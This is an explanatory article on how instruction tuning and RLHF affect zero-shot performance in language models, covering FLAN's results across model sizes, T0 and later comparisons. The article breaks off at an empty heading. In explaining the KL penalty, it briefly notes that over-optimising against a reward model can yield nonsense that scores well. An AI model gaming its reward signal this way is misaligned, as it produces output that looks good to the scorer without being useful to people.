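# Instruction tuning, RLHF and zero-shot performance in large language models: which models gain, and why

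## What zero-shot performance, instruction tuning, RLHF and emergence mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. In pretraining, developers train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The result is a base model. To turn a base model into an assistant, developers train it further on instructions paired with good answers (instruction tuning), and often also on people's choices between competing answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Post-training refers to all training after pretraining.

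Post-training often raises a model's scores even on types of tasks it did not include. In early experiments at Google and Anthropic in 2021 and 2022, only the larger models improved in this way, while the smaller ones got worse. Instruction following soon appeared on a list of "emergent abilities" of scale. Whether it belonged there depends partly on how some loosely used terms are defined, and partly on how a test converts a model's output into a score.

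### One question, two prompts

A base model is best asked for the area of Vygozero, a lake in north-western Russia, with an unfinished sentence such as "The total area of Vygozero is". *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) uses prompts of this kind, preceded by a few completed sentences about other lakes. The most likely continuation is a number, and if the model learned the right one in pretraining, it has a good chance of producing it.

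A tuned model instead receives a request, such as "What is the total area of Vygozero?" The software around the model adds markers that show where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. In the tuning examples, an answer follows these markers, so an answer is now the most likely continuation.

Without such training, an answer is only one of several plausible ways for a model to continue a question. Questions on the web also appear in quizzes, homework sheets and FAQ lists, where the next line is often another question. A base model may therefore reply with related questions, as Hanada (2026) explains in *Deep Learning for Physicists*. Fortune (2022) gave the example that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, might well respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old by writing more phrases like the request.

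Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give a more telling example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They showed the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights), a short program and asked what the list C in it was for. GPT-3 continued with four options labelled A to D, as if the question came from an exam paper. InstructGPT, their tuned version of the same model, explained the list in two sentences, though not quite correctly. They chose the prompt to illustrate this difference, but they add that GPT-3 does answer the question about half the time, so it didn't fail simply because it was unable to answer.

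### Zero-shot, few-shot and held-out tasks

A zero-shot test gives the model a description of the task and no worked examples. A few-shot test includes a few worked examples in the prompt before the question, without changing the model's weights.

Examples in the prompt can greatly improve a base model's score. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tested a Google base model of 137 billion parameters on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions on which an answer counts only if it matches the reference exactly. The model scored 18.4% zero-shot and 55.1% with ten examples in the prompt. Ten answers to other trivia questions can hardly have supplied the missing facts, so most of the gain must come from showing the model what sort of text to produce. Other researchers had written the prompts for GPT-3, which may have lowered the base model's zero-shot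 score. FLAN, the instruction-tuned version of the same model, scored 55.0% with no examples.

For a tuned model, "zero-shot" means only that the prompt contains no examples. If the tuning data contained thousands of trivia questions, the model has already seen examples of that task during tuning. Researchers who want to know whether tuning carries over to new tasks therefore exclude some tasks, called held-out tasks, from the tuning data.

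How strict that is depends on what counts as new. Some earlier work excluded only the dataset used in the test, so a model could train on one set of entailment problems (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and be tested on another. Wei and colleagues sorted 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, and counted a dataset as unseen only if tuning had used nothing from any cluster it belonged to. When they tested entailment, they also excluded paraphrase detection, a similar task, from tuning. This method requires a separately tuned model for each held-out cluster, and they acknowledge that the sorting is partly subjective. Outsiders can't apply either standard to a model whose makers keep the tuning data private.

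### The training objectives

Instruction tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example responses. It minimises this loss:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the example response to it, which is $|y|$ tokens long. $D$ is the dataset of such pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it. The term $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the $t$-th token of the response, given the prompt and the earlier response tokens $y_{<t}$. The loss is low when the model gives every token of the example response a high probability.

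Pretraining minimises the same quantity over running text, without dividing it into prompt and response. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call the result an "objective mismatch" because the model is trained to match the statistics of text, while the user wants it to do a particular task. SFT uses the same formula on different text.

RLHF changes the formula as well. It usually starts from an SFT model and needs a reward model, which is a second network that predicts which of two responses people prefer. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model learns from such pairs by minimising

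$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the person preferred, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model, with weights $\phi$, gives to response $y$. The average runs over all the compared pairs. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns a difference in scores into a probability: equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers $y_w$, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. Only differences matter, so nobody has to give a response an absolute grade.

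The language model then generates its own responses, and training adjusts it to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta}\left[\,r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

In this formula $D$ is a set of prompts, $y\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the response comes from the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The logarithm measures how much more likely the response has become than under the frozen copy. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that divergence is penalized. The penalty for a response that has become ten times more likely is $2.3\beta$. The penalty is there because a reward model scores any string of tokens, sensible or not. As Hanada explains, too much training against the reward model can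 produce nonsense that scores well. OpenAI also added a term that rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text, to limit losses on standard benchmarks.

Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) put these methods into one notation in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. In that notation, SFT raises the probability of every token in a given text with the same weight, whereas RLHF raises or lowers the probability of the model's own responses, weighting each by its reward minus the penalty.

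Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later method, learns from the same pairs of preferred and rejected responses, but without a separate reward model or generating new responses during training. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both probabilities against those the frozen reference model assigns.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or running generated code on tests. It suits mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is correct.

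### Three senses of "checkpoint", two of "emergent"

A checkpoint is one saved version of a model, and researchers use the word for versions that differ in quite different ways.

- **Model size.** Wei and colleagues tuned models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. These are different networks.
- **Training step.** Developers save one network repeatedly as training goes on. FLAN's published scores come from the version saved after 30,000 steps of tuning.
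- **Training stage.** Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, compare base checkpoints with instruction-tuned ones.

The gain from tuning varies along all three, and a result about one does not carry over to the others. A large network halfway through pretraining differs from a small network, even if the two score the same. "Size" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to parameters or to training computation. Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of the older Gopher, but its training took a similar amount of computation.

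*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In the typical pattern it describes, scores stay near chance as models grow and then rise well above it. For example, GPT-3's accuracy on a test of simple arithmetic was close to zero until the model reached 13 billion parameters.

They also call a technique emergent if it brings no improvement, or does harm, until the model is large enough. They list instruction tuning as an example and give 68 billion parameters as the size at which it began to help.

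The two claims need different evidence. A jump from chance shows up in a single curve of score against model size, while a claim about a technique depends on the gap between two curves, one with the technique and one without. In an invented example, base models of four increasing sizes score 30, 40, 50 and 60, and their tuned versions score 26, 38, 52 and 66. Tuning lowers the smallest model's score by four points and raises the largest's by six, so it is emergent in the second sense. But neither curve jumps, and none of the models has to be near chance. This ambiguity predates the later criticism of emergence in general.

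### How a test reads the answer

There are two common ways to score a model on a question with fixed options. One is rank classification, in which the tester computes the probability that the model gives to each option, such as "yes" and "no", and takes the most probable one as its answer. The model doesn't have to write anything. Wei and colleagues describe a known flaw in this method. A model can spread its probability over many ways of saying yes, which makes the probability of the word "yes" itself too low. They addressed this by listing the permitted options at the end of the prompt.

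The other way is to let the model write and have a program or another model find the answer in the text. This is closer to real use, and it is the only option for most open questions. But a model can then fail because it rambled or replied with more questions, which cannot happen in rank classification.

Some tests try to measure the two separately. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran search the raw output for each correct item, whatever the layout. They also score whether the output is a proper list of the requested kind, regardless of whether the items are true. Their main score requires both.

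An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a base model gives the right answer the highest probability on 80% of a test's questions, but writes its answers in a form the scoring program can read only half the time. After tuning, it gives the right answer the highest probability on 78% of the questions, and 98% of its answers are readable. Assume that an answer is equally likely to be readable whether or not the model gives the right answer the highest probability, and that none of its correct answers are lucky guesses.

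| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 80% | 78% |
| Gives a readable answer | 50% | 98% |
| Score on generated answers | 40% | about 76% |
| Score by rank classification | 80% | 78% |

The score on generated answers is the product of the first two rows. It nearly doubles even though knowledge falls. Better form alone would have raised it from 40% to 78.4%, but the lost knowledge lowers it by two points. Rank classification would show a small loss from the same tuning. If a few examples in the prompt made the base model's answers as readable as the tuned model's, the base model would score slightly higher.

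*Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) describes RLHF as a way to "unlock" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting. OpenAI argues that the tuning could teach the model little that was new because it used less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining. This is some evidence for OpenAI's view, but a small amount of training can still do damage.

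Khalil and Mourad found what looks like a real case of such damage. They asked open models for the areas of 100 places, sampled 8 to 12 answers per question, and counted the most frequent answer as correct if it was within 5%. The base version of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was right on 88% when it completed sentences, while the tuned version was right on 59% when asked in chat. The different prompt formats could explain that gap, so they also gave the tuned model the same unfinished sentences, and it was right on 58%. The share of places with a correct answer in at least one sample also fell, from 95% to 69%.

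They conclude that the tuned model forgot facts. A dozen samples are not quite enough to establish that, because a fact may have become rare in the output while remaining in the weights, but the form of the question does not explain the loss. Tuning does not seem to make such a loss inevitable, since in Gemma 2, which is the same size and a generation older, the gap between the base model and the tuned model in chat was only 8 points.

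## FLAN: Google's 137-billion-parameter model and the loss at 8 billion

FLAN (Finetuned Language Net) did much better than its base model on many types of task that were not included in its tuning. Google's researchers also tuned smaller models this way, and those with 8 billion parameters or fewer got worse at such tasks.

### How Google trained it

FLAN's base model was LaMDA-PT, which Google also used to make its dialogue system, LaMDA. Google pretrained LaMDA-PT on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue, Wikipedia and some computer code. About 90% of the text was in English.

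Wei and colleagues built the tuning data from existing public datasets because writing a large set of new tasks would have taken too much work. They grouped the 62 datasets into twelve clusters, the largest of which are summarisation (11 datasets), translation (8) and entailment (7). For each dataset they wrote ten templates, which are short instructions with gaps for the data. One entailment template contains a passage and a question about whether a statement follows from it. Up to three of the ten templates reverse the task. With film reviews, for example, the model normally has to judge whether a review is positive. In the reversed template it has to write a negative review, and a negative review from the dataset serves as the answer.

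The word OPTIONS introduces the list of permitted answers at the end of a prompt. According to the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, the model should soon stop giving probability to words outside the list, because in training the next word always comes from it.

The datasets differ enormously in size. Some of the translation sets have more than ten million examples, while CommitmentBank, an entailment set, has 250. The team used at most 30,000 examples from each, and drew from dataset $i$ with probability

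$$p_i = \frac{\min(n_i,\,3000)}{\sum_j \min(n_j,\,3000)}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of examples in it. Under this rule the largest translation set comes up only twelve times as often as CommitmentBank.

Tuning ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, for a total of at most 246 million tokens, or one ten-thousandth of the pretraining text. It took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips.

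Google tuned a separate model for each of the ten task types it tested, leaving that type out of the tuning data, so "FLAN" is a set of models and its published scores don't all come from one. For example, the model tested on translating French was tuned without any translation tasks, while the tuning data for the model tested on entailment included them. Google released the code for building the dataset, and OpenAI later tuned GPT-3 on FLAN's data as a comparison for InstructGPT.

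### Results by type of task

The table shows selected zero-shot results. FLAN's scores are averages over its templates. Most scores are percentages of correct answers. The translation rows use BLEU and the CommonGen row uses ROUGE-1, which both measure overlap with a reference text on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Base, zero-shot | Base, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot | GPT-3, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
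| ANLI round 3 (entailment) | 39.3 | 40.7 | 47.0 | 34.5 |
| RTE (entailment) | 73.3 | 70.8 | 78.3 | 63.5 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 81.0 | 80.0 | 80.2 | 60.5 |
| OpenBookQA (science, with a relevant fact supplied) | 41.8 | 50.6 | 77.4 | 57.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 42.0 | 49.4 | 61.7 | 51.4 |
| Natural Questions (facts, free answer) | 3.2 | 22.1 | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 | 21.2 |
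| English to Romanian | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 | 14.1 |
| CommonGen (a sentence from given concepts) | 3.9 | 56.7 | 54.6 | – |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 71.6 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 34.9 | 58.9 | 72.1 | – |
| StoryCloze (choose the ending of a story) | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 | 83.2 |
| HellaSwag (choose the continuation) | 57.0 | 58.8 | 56.4 | 78.9 |
| Winogrande (what a sentence refers to) | 68.3 | 68.4 | 67.3 | 70.2 |
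| ReCoRD (fill in a missing name) | 87.8 | 87.6 | 67.8 | 90.2 |

The largest gains are on tasks where the untuned model rarely produced a usable answer, such as translation and turning data into text. Without examples, the untuned model scored 51.0% on SST-2, where guessing gives 50%, and FLAN scored 92.6%.

Entailment improved by less, but GPT-3 was weak at it too. Wei and colleagues cite a suggestion from GPT-3's developers that ordinary text rarely contains pairs of sentences with a verdict on whether one follows from the other, so the task is awkward to phrase as a continuation. FLAN's templates phrase it as a question instead. FLAN scored 47.0% on ANLI round 3, above the 43.5% of BERT-large, a much smaller model trained on labelled examples of the task. But on most datasets a model trained for the particular task still did better, for example 92.5% on RTE against FLAN's 78.3%.

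The headline result was that FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. For that count, Wei and colleagues took the template that scored best on development data, a small set of labelled examples kept apart for such choices. If FLAN's mean over templates is used instead, the count is 19. The one that changes sides is Winogrande, where the best template scored 71.2% and the mean was 67.3%, against 70.2% for GPT-3. (The first version of the paper also had 19, but only because it tested TriviaQA on a different set of questions from the one OpenAI had used.)

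So the choice barely affects the count, though it can greatly change a single score. On CommitmentBank the mean was 64.1% and the chosen template scored 83.9%, a difference of about eleven answers on a test set of 56 questions. On the first round of ANLI the chosen template did slightly worse than the mean. The mean is the better estimate of what users would get with their own instructions, and it doesn't require labelled examples to choose a template.

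GPT-3 is a different network with different pretraining data, so only a comparison with FLAN's own base model isolates the effect of tuning. *Introducing FLAN* (Bosma and Wei, 2021) reported gains over the base model on all but four of the 25 datasets. The mean scores in the final paper add a fifth exception, BoolQ, where FLAN scored 0.8 points lower. The other four are among seven tests of commonsense reasoning and coreference (working out what a word refers to), so FLAN beat its base model on only three of those seven.

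Wei and colleagues attribute this to the form of the tasks. In most of these tests, the model has to finish a sentence or paragraph, which it already learned to do in pretraining. An instruction adds almost nothing, so learning to follow instructions should not help.

That fits five of the seven, where FLAN and its base score within a point of each other. It fits the other two less well, because a redundant instruction should barely change the score. FLAN gained 12.7 points on StoryCloze, which is also a continuation task, and lost 20 on ReCoRD. The OPTIONS list may partly explain the difference. According to an earlier version of the paper, listing the options lowered FLAN's scores on HellaSwag, PIQA, ReCoRD, Winogrande and WSC273, so the team left the list out for those five tasks, which did not include StoryCloze.

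Overlap between the tests and the pretraining text probably explains little of FLAN's gain over its base model. The team found considerable overlap, but scores on the questions without it were mostly no lower, and the base model was pretrained on the same text. FLAN also failed to follow some instructions, such as giving the second word of a sentence. When asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question instead.

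### The base model's prompts

Wei and colleagues gave FLAN and its base model different prompts. The base model could hardly follow FLAN's instructions and scored near zero on most tasks that required it to generate text. Asked to translate "The dog runs." into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". They therefore tested it with the prompts that OpenAI had written for GPT-3, which resemble text that might have been in its pretraining data.

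Testing LaMDA-PT, the base model, with OpenAI's prompts is fairer to it than using FLAN's own prompts would have been, but OpenAI had fitted the wording to GPT-3. Each zero-shot gain therefore reflects both the tuning and a difference in prompts, including the OPTIONS list.

On the six translation tests, the base model averages 10.0 zero-shot and 31.7 with a few examples, while FLAN averages 31.0 zero-shot. Examples therefore improve the base model's translation scores about as much as instruction tuning does, and the same is roughly true of CommonGen and SST-2. The base model could already do these tasks once it had seen what sort of output to give. On OpenBookQA, QQP and ANLI, examples close much less of the gap between the base model's zero-shot score and FLAN's, or hardly any of it.

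Wei and colleagues also trained a variant of FLAN with up to 16 examples in its prompts, so the two models can be compared when both see examples. On WebNLG, another data-to-text set, they score about the same, with 68.5 for FLAN and 68.3 for the base model. On OpenBookQA, FLAN is still far ahead, at 77.2% against 50.6%. The base model's examples had to fit into 1,024 tokens, and nobody searched for the best number of them, so its few-shot scores may not be the best it can do either.

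An experiment that the paper presents for another purpose provides a better check. Prompt tuning keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a short run of numerical vectors placed before the input. In effect, each model gets a prompt fitted to it, so the wording OpenAI chose no longer matters. The team did this for eight datasets, each time using a version of FLAN that had been instruction-tuned without any data from that dataset's cluster. With 32 training examples, the base model averages 63.8 and FLAN 78.1. With the full training sets, the averages are 79.2 and 87.4, and FLAN is ahead on all eight datasets.

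Instruction tuning therefore changed more than the model's response to badly chosen prompts, at least on these tasks. The gap narrows from about 14 points to 8 as the prompt is trained on more data. On ReCoRD, one of the eight tasks, the 20-point loss disappears with the full training set, where FLAN scores 85.1 and the base model 84.8. FLAN could still fill in the missing name, but its instruction templates brought out that ability less well than GPT-3's format did for the base model.

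### What the gain depends on

Wei and colleagues changed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. They began with the number of clusters in the tuning data. They kept entailment, closed-book questions (factual questions with no passage to consult) and commonsense for testing, and added the other clusters one by one, largest first, except for two that were too similar to the tests.

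| Clusters used in tuning | Datasets | Average on held-out clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 11 | 49.9 |
| + translation | 20 | 55.0 |
| + reading comprehension | 26 | 59.3 |
| + sentiment | 30 | 59.2 |
| + data to text | 34 | 60.8 |
| + coreference | 37 | 61.9 |
| + miscellaneous | 39 | 63.5 |

The average rises at every step except sentiment and shows no sign of levelling off. The team added the clusters in only one order, and each might have added more or less at another place in it, so the results don't establish that sentiment data is useless or that reading comprehension is worth four points. Each new cluster also brings new datasets, and more datasets help even when the number of clusters stays the same. Going from one dataset per cluster to four raised the average by almost 10 points. The number of templates made little difference. The team had written ten per dataset to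 keep the model from overfitting to one wording, and was surprised to find that one template did about as well.

The team also tested whether the instructions mattered or practice on many tasks was enough, by tuning the model in two other ways. In one, the model saw only inputs and answers, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation. In the other, the name of the task and dataset came before each input. The first row of the next table gives the base model's average on the same datasets, with GPT-3's prompts.

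| Prompt in tuning | Prompt in the test | Entailment | Reading | Closed-book | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | GPT-3's format | 47.0 | 60.9 | 35.9 | 10.0 | 38.5 |
| Input only | Instruction | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Dataset name | Instruction | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Dataset name | Dataset name | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Instruction (FLAN) | Instruction | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |

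Wei and colleagues conclude that instructions are crucial. Compared with the base model, tuning on bare inputs and answers gives no gain on average and lowers the score on closed-book questions by ten points. Adding a name for each task gives about half of FLAN's gain, even though a label such as "Translation: WMT'14 to French" is hardly an instruction. The other half comes from writing the instructions as full sentences.

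The entailment column seems to favour dataset names, but this is mostly CommitmentBank again, with its 56 questions.

### Five model sizes

To test the effect of scale, the team tuned models of all five sizes, with the same seven tuning clusters and the same held-out clusters as in the cluster experiment. They compared each model's average zero-shot accuracy on 13 held-out datasets with that of its untuned version.

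The tuned model did worse than the untuned one at 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, but much better at 68 billion and 137 billion. The paper presents these results in a graph, and the Alignment Newsletter's estimate from that graph is an average gain of about 15 points for the two large models. The graph clearly shows losses for the three smaller models, but the paper doesn't give a figure for them.

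An earlier version of the paper also showed results on the tasks used in tuning, where models of every size improved by a large margin. So the small models had learned from the training, but what they learned did not carry over to new types of task.

Google tested no models between 8 and 68 billion parameters in the experiment, so the change from loss to gain could lie anywhere in that range. The list of emergent abilities later gave 68 billion as the figure for instruction tuning, but that is only the smallest size at which Google saw a gain.

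The experiment also used only one division of the clusters into tuning and test, which Wei and colleagues regret in an appendix. On reading comprehension and sentiment, both tuning clusters in this experiment, the larger untuned models did worse zero-shot than the smaller ones. GPT-3 had shown similar drops on some datasets. Wei and colleagues write that using several divisions would probably have smoothed this out. When untuned performance varies erratically with size, the measured gain from tuning is less reliable. Still, a loss at three sizes followed by a gain of about 15 points at the next two seems too large a pattern to attribute to an unlucky choice of clusters.

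### Did the small models run out of capacity?

Wei and colleagues suggest that a small model may get worse at new tasks because learning roughly 40 tasks takes up all its capacity. In their explanation, a large model also uses some capacity on those tasks but has enough left to learn how to follow instructions in general, which helps with new tasks. Bosma and Wei similarly suggest that models that are too small might not have enough parameters for a large number of tasks.

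The team could have tested this guess. If learning many tasks fills a small model's capacity, then tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on fewer tasks should harm it less, and adding clusters should lower its held-out score. Adding clusters raised the score in the cluster experiment, but Google reported that experiment for the full-sized model, not the 8-billion-parameter one. Models of every size improved on the tuning tasks, which is consistent with the guess but also with almost any explanation in which small models learn those tasks too narrowly.

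Taken literally, the guess is also hard to reconcile with the amount of data. Tuning used at most 246 million tokens, so an 8-billion-parameter model has more than 30 parameters for every token. The 422-million-parameter model has fewer than two, which makes a shortage of capacity more plausible. At 8 billion parameters, the explanation needs a weaker form, in which pretraining has already used most of the weights and the new tasks overwrite some of what the model learned. The remedy would then be to protect the old knowledge, for example by mixing pretraining text into the tuning data, which the FLAN experiments did not try.

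Training for too long may also explain why the smaller models got worse. The paper describes one recipe for all sizes, with the same learning rate and 30,000 steps, and reports results from the final checkpoint. A schedule that suits a model of 137 billion parameters may be too long for one of 2 billion. The Alignment Newsletter describes an earlier experiment by Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues, who tuned a model of 770 million parameters on yes/no questions and tested it on new datasets. It did better than a rival question-answering model, but its performance fell if training went on too long. If the same thing happened to Google's small models, an earlier checkpoint would have shown a smaller loss in performance, or even a gain.

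A third explanation comes from work on much smaller models. *CLASS-IT* (2025) tested instruction tuning on models trained on roughly as much language as a child encounters. Tuning helped somewhat when the models were then trained further on a specific task, and less clearly in zero-shot tests. The researchers suspect that tuning greatly shifts such small models' probabilities. They also note that the zero-shot tests measured grammar and factual knowledge, whereas the tuning had taught conversation and question answering. On this view, a small model loses some of its general command of language while it learns the format, and the tests measure only the loss. This is a hypothesis, and FLAN's held-out tests were of a different kind, but it doesn't assume a limit on how many tasks a model can hold.

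Other small models have gained from instruction tuning, so a fixed limit at 8 billion parameters is unlikely. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which BART, a model with 140 million parameters, got better at unseen tasks after tuning on instructions with examples. *Data-Efficiency with a Single GPU* (2022), a study of models with fewer than 500 million parameters, compares FLAN's loss with the consistent gains that Gupta and colleagues found at 3 billion parameters and fewer, and calls the findings contradictory. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) states that models from 77 million to 540 billion parameters can all benefit from instruction tuning.

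None of these studies reran Google's experiment, so they don't settle why its small models got worse. They used different kinds of networks, pretraining text, task mixtures and instruction wording, and any of these differences might explain the disagreement. The best-known contrary result appeared within weeks of FLAN, when another group reported zero-shot gains for T0, a tuned model with 11 billion parameters.

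## T0, Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM: gains in smaller models

T0 has 11 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as FLAN, yet instruction tuning improved it on every held-out dataset in its main test. A year later Google reported gains at every size from 80 million to 540 billion parameters, including 8 billion, the size at which tuning had made FLAN worse. The later experiments differed from FLAN's in so many ways that it is hard to say what removed the loss.

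### The T0 experiment

FLAN and GPT-3 are decoder-only networks, in which the prompt and the answer form one sequence and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. T0's base model is a version of Google's T5, an encoder-decoder. The encoder processes the whole prompt, so the network can use later words to interpret earlier ones, and the decoder then generates the answer. Google pretrained T5 by removing short stretches from a trillion tokens of web text and training the network to fill them in, a method called masked language modelling. Filling gaps is poor preparation for answering prompts, so T5 was then trained on another 100 billion tokens to predict the next token, as decoder-only models are, before the tuning began.

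T0 comes from BigScience, an open research project with about 600 members. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) describe in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* how they collected the prompts through an open call, which drew 36 contributors from 24 institutions in eight countries. The prompts had to be grammatical and clear to a fluent speaker who had never seen the task, but the team otherwise encouraged variety. In one prompt for paraphrase detection, an administrator of the website Quora asks whether to merge two users' questions. Other prompts reverse the task, as some of FLAN's templates do.

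The team held out four types of task: entailment, coreference, sentence completion and word sense disambiguation (deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences). They chose entailment partly because most people can do it without practice. They tested one model on all four types, whereas Google had tuned a separate FLAN for each type of task.

Webson and colleagues scored T0 by rank classification on every available prompt for a dataset. They reported the median and the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the scores. They didn't pick the best prompt, because then the test would no longer be truly zero-shot.

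T0 matched or beat GPT-3, which is 16 times as large, on 9 of the 11 held-out datasets. It beat FLAN on two entailment datasets, CommitmentBank and RTE, roughly matched it on two sentence-completion datasets, and did worse on ANLI and Winogrande. A 3-billion-parameter version of T0 also improved on its base model.

T0's median accuracy, averaged over the 11 datasets, is 62.5%, compared with 43.2% for its base model and 41.7% for guessing. Part of this 19-point gain reflects prompts that did not suit the base model. Both models received the same prompts, which were written as instructions, whereas Google gave FLAN's base model GPT-3's prompts. T0's base model therefore started close to chance, so tuning had almost no room to make it worse.

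GPT-3 had the same difficulty. Webson and colleagues tested it on RTE with T0's ten prompts, one of which was OpenAI's own. It scored 58.8% on OpenAI's prompt and a median of 53% on the other nine. Guessing gives about 50% on RTE.

T0 lost to GPT-3 on two datasets, HellaSwag and Winogrande. Both can take the form of an unfinished text, for which Wei and colleagues had called instructions largely redundant. The T0 team therefore tested them again without instructions. On HellaSwag the score rose from a median of 33.65% to 57.93%, about the same as FLAN's, so the instructions had hurt T0's performance on a task it could do fairly well. They explain only part of the deficit, however, since GPT-3 scored 78.9%. On Winogrande, removing the instructions made no real difference.

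### T0's two explanations for the disagreement with FLAN

Webson and colleagues were surprised that tuning had harmed Google's 8-billion-parameter model but helped their own 3-billion-parameter model. They offered two possible reasons. Masked language modelling may prepare a model better for tuning, and their prompts were more varied in length and style than FLAN's.

They tested the effect of prompt variety by tuning T0 with different numbers of prompts per dataset. Moving from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of the 11 datasets and narrowed the spread on 7. Adding the reversed tasks, for an average of about eight prompts, raised the median on 9 and narrowed the spread on 8. Extra templates made little difference in FLAN's version of this experiment, perhaps because they were too similar.

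But T0 improved substantially over its base model even with a single prompt per dataset, so the number of prompts per dataset can't be what turned a loss into a gain. One prompt per dataset still gives a varied collection, though, because 36 people wrote the prompts.

Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) at Google later tested FLAN's data more directly. In *The Flan Collection*, they tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on several public collections and tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. It scored 41.4% zero-shot with FLAN's original data and 46.1% with BigScience's prompts. Guessing gives 25%, and an untuned T5 of this size does no better even with five examples, so FLAN's data clearly helped a small model too.

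The best evidence for the other explanation is an experiment by Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* They pretrained several kinds of network on the same 168 billion tokens, tuned each on T0's data, and tested them on T0's held-out datasets. The encoder-decoders had 11 billion parameters and the others 4.8 billion, so pretraining them took similar amounts of compute.

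| Network | Pretraining | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only | Continuing text | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| Decoder-only | Filling gaps | – | 50.3 |
| Decoder-only, prompt read in both directions | Continuing text | 41.8 | 54.0 |
| Decoder-only, prompt read in both directions | Filling gaps | – | 55.2 |
| Encoder-decoder | Continuing text | 41.7 | 45.8 |
| Encoder-decoder | Filling gaps | – | 60.6 |

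T0's combination of an encoder-decoder and masked pretraining scored more than five points higher than any other. Both were needed, since an encoder-decoder pretrained to continue text came last and masked pretraining did not improve the decoder-only model.

The model in the first row is the most relevant to the disagreement with FLAN. It is a decoder-only model with the same kind of pretraining as FLAN, and it gained nine points with fewer than 8 billion parameters. T0's base model may explain why T0 gained so much, but a decoder-only model of this size can also gain.

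These base models also score near chance, so again it is unclear whether tuning could have lowered their scores. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this with a second test of about 30 datasets, using prompts modelled on those OpenAI had written for GPT-3. On this test the ordinary decoder-only model began at 44.2%, well above the 33% expected from guessing, and still rose to 50.4%. Some of that rise is not transfer to new tasks, because the test includes three datasets from the tuning data and others of the same types as those in the tuning data.

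The BLOOM family of multilingual decoder-only models shows a similar pattern. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues (2022) tuned BLOOM on an extended version of T0's data in 46 languages. Scores on held-out tests improved even at 560 million parameters, and the gain grew with size. Untuned BLOOM scored near chance on these tests even at 176 billion parameters. The researchers attributed this to zero-shot testing with prompts that had not been adapted to the model.

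### Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM: gains at every size

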